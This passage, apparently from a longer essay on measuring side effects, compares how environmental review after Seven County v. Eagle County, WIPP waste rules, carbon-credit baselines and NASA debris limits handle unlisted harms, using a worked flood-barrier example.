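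The law doesn't limit any quantity, so an agency can find that a project will do great damage and still approve it, provided it has considered the damage properly. The law also doesn't set how far along a chain of events a study must go, so agencies and courts have to decide.

The Supreme Court dealt with that question in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved it had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the study inadequate because it didn't fully examine the effects of extra drilling in the basin or of refining the oil far away.

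All eight justices who took part sided with the railway's supporters. The majority held that the board didn't have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, even if those effects were foreseeable. It also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far such studies should go. An agency may still have to consider distant or delayed effects of the project itself, such as pollution that flows down a river. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway because of what others did with the oil.

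The ruling sensibly limits what an agency must study before a court will accept the agency's decision. Without some limit, opponents could delay almost any project by naming one more consequence. But the ruling is about legal duties, not about what a project causes. Whether the railway causes the drilling doesn't depend on who has the authority to regulate the drilling.

Evidence on the accuracy of such studies is limited. Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, found that measurable predictions in Australian studies were on average 44 per cent accurate, and less accurate when the actual impact was worse than predicted.

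### Trying the rules on the flood barrier

An evaluator who borrowed these methods for the flood barrier would get very different results for year 40:

| Borrowed method | Households with and without the barrier | Change in expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| WIPP: society stays as it is at release | 100 and 100 | −9 |
| *Seven County*: leave out separate projects | 150 and 150 | −13.5 |
| Older carbon credits: the builder makes the forecast | 2,000 and 300 | −10 |
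| Newer carbon credits: an outside body makes the forecast | 2,000 and 150 | +5 |

The third row assumes that the builder predicts 300 households without the barrier. The fourth row assumes that the outside body correctly predicts 150, and only this method detects the harm.

The WIPP assumption fails here because the barrier changes what people do. A repository deep underground has little effect on how much oil companies drill, so past drilling is a fair guide to the risk. For the barrier, it would be better to follow the EPA by using the growth rates of other protected plains in the same region and updating them every few years, as the department does with drilling.

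Under *Seven County*, an agency could probably leave out the new houses. The majority's example of a separate project was housing that someone might someday build near a highway. An impact measure with the same boundary would miss the barrier's main side effect.

The rules are more useful for the parts of the problem that don't depend on people's reactions. They show that a regulator can set a time horizon in advance, prevent the developer from choosing the baseline, and limit the credit given for future maintenance. NASA's limits also show that engineers can do such calculations before launch with standard software.

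These rules give much less reason to hope that we can catch harms nobody has listed. NASA limited explosions after rocket stages had exploded, and the EPA limited releases of plutonium because people already knew it was dangerous. The FCC received requests for rules on how bright satellites look from the ground, but it declined to adopt any for now and asked for further comments. A satellite can therefore meet every debris limit and still spoil astronomers' observations by leaving a bright streak across a telescope's image.

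A limit on a known harm can increase another harm that the rules don't cover. To protect people on the ground, NASA suggests materials that burn up during re-entry, and notes that aluminium is less likely to survive than titanium or steel. The casualty limit therefore gives designers a reason to choose aluminium. Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, found aluminium and other metals from burned-up spacecraft in about 10 per cent of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. None of the debris limits covers aluminium's effects on the atmosphere, and scientists don't yet know how much these metals will affect the ozone layer or the climate.

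Environmental review comes closer to a general search for side effects, because agencies have to look for any significant effect they can reasonably foresee, but it doesn't limit those effects. The EPA's waste rules also include a precaution that would help with unexpected problems. A repository's designers must choose a system that lets people remove most of the waste for a reasonable time after disposal. Much like a penalty on lost reachability, this requirement keeps removal possible without anyone having to predict what might go wrong. At WIPP, though, removal gets harder as the salt closes in around the waste.
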